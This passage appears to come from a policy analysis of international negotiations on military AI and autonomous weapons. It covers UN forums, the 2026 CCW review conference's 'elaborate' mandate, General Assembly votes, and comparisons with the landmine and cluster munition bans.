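Egypt made the firmest case to the United Nations for moving the subject into a UN forum. It acknowledged that the various initiatives had raised awareness, but warned that they could become competing processes. It wanted a "universal, independent, single-track and trusted platform" under the UN. It did not think the expert group in Geneva could fill this role, because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has limited membership and the group's mandate is narrow.

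Pakistan also put the UN at the centre but proposed dividing the work among several bodies. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 65 states, would handle AI's risks to nuclear stability. The UN Disarmament Commission would write guidelines on building confidence between armed forces, and the First Committee would review regular reports on military AI. The CCW would negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Pakistan saw value in initiatives outside the UN but thought they lacked universal participation and formal legitimacy. On this view, it can attend REAIM summits without contradiction, as long as they supplement UN talks.

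Among other Southern governments, Indonesia wanted all states to have "an equal voice", whatever their level of AI development. Iran preferred binding rules but insisted that the UN work by consensus. The General Assembly had affirmed that existing international law applies fully to AI, but Iran thought it premature to say so. Argentina warned against general or premature rules that could hold back legitimate defence technology.

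These replies show wide support for using the UN, but UN bodies differ in their membership and in how they make decisions. The Conference on Disarmament, unlike the General Assembly, has a limited membership and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A government may want that power for itself even if it also wants every state to have an equal voice.

### The summit hosts go to the General Assembly

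The Netherlands and South Korea have a strong answer to the charge that they are keeping military AI away from the UN, because they took the issue to the General Assembly themselves. Their first resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, led the Secretary-General to request views. Peru and Israel were among the states that voted for the resolution.

Some states also criticized the resolution. The Assembly asked states to focus on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, which it was already discussing separately. Egypt replied that no meaningful discussion could overlook autonomous weapons, and Mexico wanted to treat them as an integral part of the subject. Keeping the subjects separate avoids duplicating the Geneva talks, but it leaves autonomous weapons, the use that worries these governments most, to those talks, which work by consensus.

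The hosts also brought the language of the summits to the UN. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN disarmament office, the General Assembly resolved to bridge divides between countries over "responsible AI in the military domain". Several states later told the Secretary-General that they opposed norms of responsible development and use because the concept lacked consensus. This confirms the fear that ideas from the summits would shape the UN's work. But at the General Assembly, unlike at the summits, every member could propose other wording and vote on the result.

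In his 2025 report, the Secretary-General noted that states had discussed military AI mostly outside the UN. He recommended that the Assembly take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process". Some governments suggested a working group open to all members, while at least one thought it the wrong time for a new UN process. The Assembly then chose a modest option in resolution 80/58. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, reports that the Assembly agreed in 2025 to hold informal exchanges in 2026. These give states outside the summits a place to discuss military AI, but fall far short of the rule-making platform that Egypt requested.

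At A Coruña, the endorsing states noted both resolutions and described REAIM as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement other initiatives. Many governments at the consultations were willing to give it a similar role. They preferred the UN for talks between states, and a significant number thought REAIM might have to change its structure and aims to leave the UN more room.

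## Whether a forum open to all can produce rules

Governments that want the UN to make the rules still have to choose between consensus in the CCW and majority votes in the General Assembly. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Three weeks later, the CCW's parties discussed the same subject in Geneva and could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

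### The proposals before the review conference

After three years of work, the CCW expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, and the review conference in November had to decide what to do with it.

Pressure for negotiations had been growing for a year. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations "within the CCW", as recorded in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. In September Sri Lanka's ambassador asked for "an explicit negotiating mandate", according to *Permanent Representative Sumith Dassanayake calls for negotiating a Legally Binding Instrument*, from the country's Permanent Mission to the UN.

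Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, presents this as a one-year extension of the deadline. His proposal also gave negotiators five more days in total.

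Early in the conference, a clear majority backed the slower plan, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. At the midpoint, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A state could be among the 98 without supporting either timetable, because the count covers only support for a binding instrument.

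### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to object to observer organisations speaking, especially the European Union, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, NPR reported in *Killer robots* (2026).

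The negotiations over the mandate took place behind closed doors. The fullest account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Its verdict is partisan, but it gives a specific sequence of drafts, and other reports agree on how the negotiations ended.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
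|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
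| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years and left its legal status open. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss ambassador presided over the conference, so the ministry had reason to present the outcome favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought.

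Løvold's conclusion goes a little too far. The United States had asked for five years and for guidelines that could not be binding. It got two years, and whether the result will be binding was left open. The task has also grown. Under the 2023 mandate the expert group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now governments are to draft the instrument itself.

But campaigners had predicted this sort of progress, complaining in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that the drafters of the 2023 mandate had designed it "to give an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". Three years later the parties had replaced the mandate's term for drafting with a synonym. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the next stage should determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries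 open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This is close to the two-part treaty that the Southern regional conferences wanted, but the parties had just deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions from the mandate.

Pakistan said on the Tuesday that the decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Afterwards Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any party could have blocked the text, but all of them, including Brazil and Pakistan, let it through, evidently because they preferred a weak mandate to none.

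### What the veto is for

The usual defence of consensus is that rules on weapons achieve little unless the states that have the weapons accept them. A veto gives those states a reason to stay in the negotiations.

The defence is incomplete, because Russia and the United States did not need a veto to avoid new obligations. They could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join it. Instead they fought over one verb until shortly before dawn, which suggests that they expected a treaty to disadvantage them even if they stayed out, perhaps through pressure from allies, buyers or their own publics. Another possible explanation is that diplomats without instructions tend to refuse.

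The convention has a poor record of producing rules, but its parties did adopt a protocol in 2003 on explosive remnants of war, which both Russia and the United States later joined. That contradicts a claim in the Guardian, repeated in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. The protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions after a conflict and doesn't ban any weapons, so consensus seems to work in Geneva when the major powers have little to give up.

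The veto can also serve the majority. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The proposal failed because some 50 states objected, many of which had already accepted a complete ban elsewhere. Southern governments could also block an instrument in 2028 if it turned out to be a set of optional guidelines, but they would still have no treaty.

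### What the General Assembly's votes can do

Russia has lost every General Assembly vote on the subject. In 2023, the First Committee approved a draft resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and China, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. The Assembly adopted the text that December as resolution 78/241.

In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3 in favour of the text, with 13 abstentions. Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in opposing it. In 2025, 156 states voted in favour. The United States, which had supported the text in both earlier votes, voted against it, as did Israel, Belarus, North Korea and Russia. Support returned almost to the level of the first vote in October 2026, when 163 states voted in favour. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* also records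 this total.

Majorities in the UN General Assembly have produced reports and meetings on autonomous weapons but no obligations. In resolution 78/241, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and a year later it convened informal consultations in New York. The consultations were open to states outside the CCW and covered issues that the CCW's group in Geneva tends to leave out, such as human rights and the risk of armed groups obtaining the weapons.

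The Assembly could also vote to open treaty negotiations, but the 163 votes for the 2025 resolution are a poor guide to the result. India, for example, voted for the resolution while still opposing a treaty. The campaign's figure of 98 states is a better guide. Abstentions do not count in Assembly votes, so if all 98 voted in favour, the motion would pass even under a two-thirds rule unless 50 or more states voted against.

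It is much less certain that all 98 would do so. In Brazil's statement, 42 countries offered to negotiate inside the CCW. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate in Geneva, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Some of these governments may want a treaty only if the main military powers help write it.

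### Two ways around the CCW

The nuclear ban treaty shows how fast the Assembly can work. In December 2016, 113 states voted to start negotiations, 35 voted against and 13 abstained. The negotiating conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has since joined the treaty.

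The alternative is for a group of governments to negotiate outside the UN, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 the CCW's parties, meeting in Geneva, tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada responded by inviting sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October, and a year later they had a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In November 2006 the CCW's parties, again in Geneva, failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, so Norway started a separate process within months. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin.

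An independent process needs a government willing to lead and fund it, as Canada and Norway did for the earlier treaties. The seven states behind the one-year proposal, three of them from the Global South, are obvious candidates. But they proposed talks under the CCW, and the proposal does not commit any of them to hosting talks elsewhere.

### Whether a treaty would restrain states outside it

Treaty supporters argue that a ban changes behaviour even among states that reject it, because it stigmatises the weapon. Manufacturers lose customers, banks become wary and allied armies refuse to join operations that use the weapon.

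Both earlier bans provide evidence for this. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still did by the early 2020s, some of them outside the treaty. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, yet its last manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. But the United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the public campaign against mines deserves some of the credit for these changes.

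The stigma against cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines has held up badly in war. Governments appear to respect such a stigma only until they believe they need the weapon. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025.

Autonomous weapons are probably a harder case than mines. Many generals had come to see anti-personnel mines as dispensable, and mines leave physical evidence of who broke the rules. Armies now see autonomy as a way to keep drones flying when an enemy jams their radio links. Breaches of rules on autonomous weapons would also be harder to prove. But few armies depend on fully autonomous weapons yet. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones that choose their own targets have appeared in some conflicts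 but are not widely used. It is easier to stigmatise a weapon before armies have organised themselves around it, as happened with blinding lasers, which were banned in 1995.

Even an effective treaty on autonomous weapons would not address much of the present harm, because it would not cover drones that people control remotely. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures cited by NPR, and people still control such drones.

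### Whether the alternatives are any more inclusive

Southern governments object to summits whose hosts choose the guests, but a similar objection could be made to an independent treaty process. Governments had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban before they could take full part in the final negotiations on landmines, and the organisers of the cluster munitions talks set a comparable condition. Governments that did not meet these conditions could attend only as observers.

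Supporters correctly reply that any state can join the finished treaty, but the REAIM texts also stayed open for endorsement after the summits. A government that joins late can choose whether to accept the rules but has no say in what they are. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties also forbid reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from particular clauses.

In the earlier treaty processes, any state that accepted the aim could join and help negotiate the text. At a REAIM summit, the host controls both who takes part and how the text is negotiated. A Southern government that objects to the hosts' control can therefore consistently reject the summits and support an independent treaty process. If it objects instead because it thinks all states should write the rules for military AI, only the General Assembly meets its standard.

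The CCW does not meet that standard either. Several Caribbean states are outside the convention, so not all the governments that adopted the CARICOM declaration could take part in the November 2026 decision. Access is also uneven among the parties. Schialer and Thöni held closed preparatory consultations with missions in Geneva, where fewer governments have missions than in New York. The final negotiations ran through the night, which is easier for delegations large enough to work in shifts.

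The 2025 annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In a written statement, Brazil regretted that the chair of the expert group had been unable to report to the meeting in person.

In November, however, the states that wanted a treaty lost because of the decision rule, and better access would not have changed the result. They were a majority of those present, a Peruvian had drafted the main proposal, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama had helped to write its rival.

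### What would settle the disputes

If the parties to the CCW adopt a protocol with prohibitions in 2028, those who defended this slow route will have been right that it can produce rules. A further extension that year would be hard to explain except as obstruction. An early sign will be whether the first drafts of 2027 contain any obligations, or whether delegations spend another year on the status of the text.

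A vote on a First Committee resolution to open negotiations by a fixed date, without requiring consensus, would show how much support there is for moving the talks out of Geneva. The states to watch are those that have asked for a treaty only within the CCW, including the larger European ones. If they abstained, a treaty would still be possible, but fewer arms producers would join it.

How a treaty will affect states outside it is the hardest thing to establish in advance. Researchers would need to record what the main producers now buy, export and permit their forces to do, then compare that with their conduct some years after a ban. A change in what the United States or Russia bought would be good evidence for the stigma argument, especially if the change lasted through a war.
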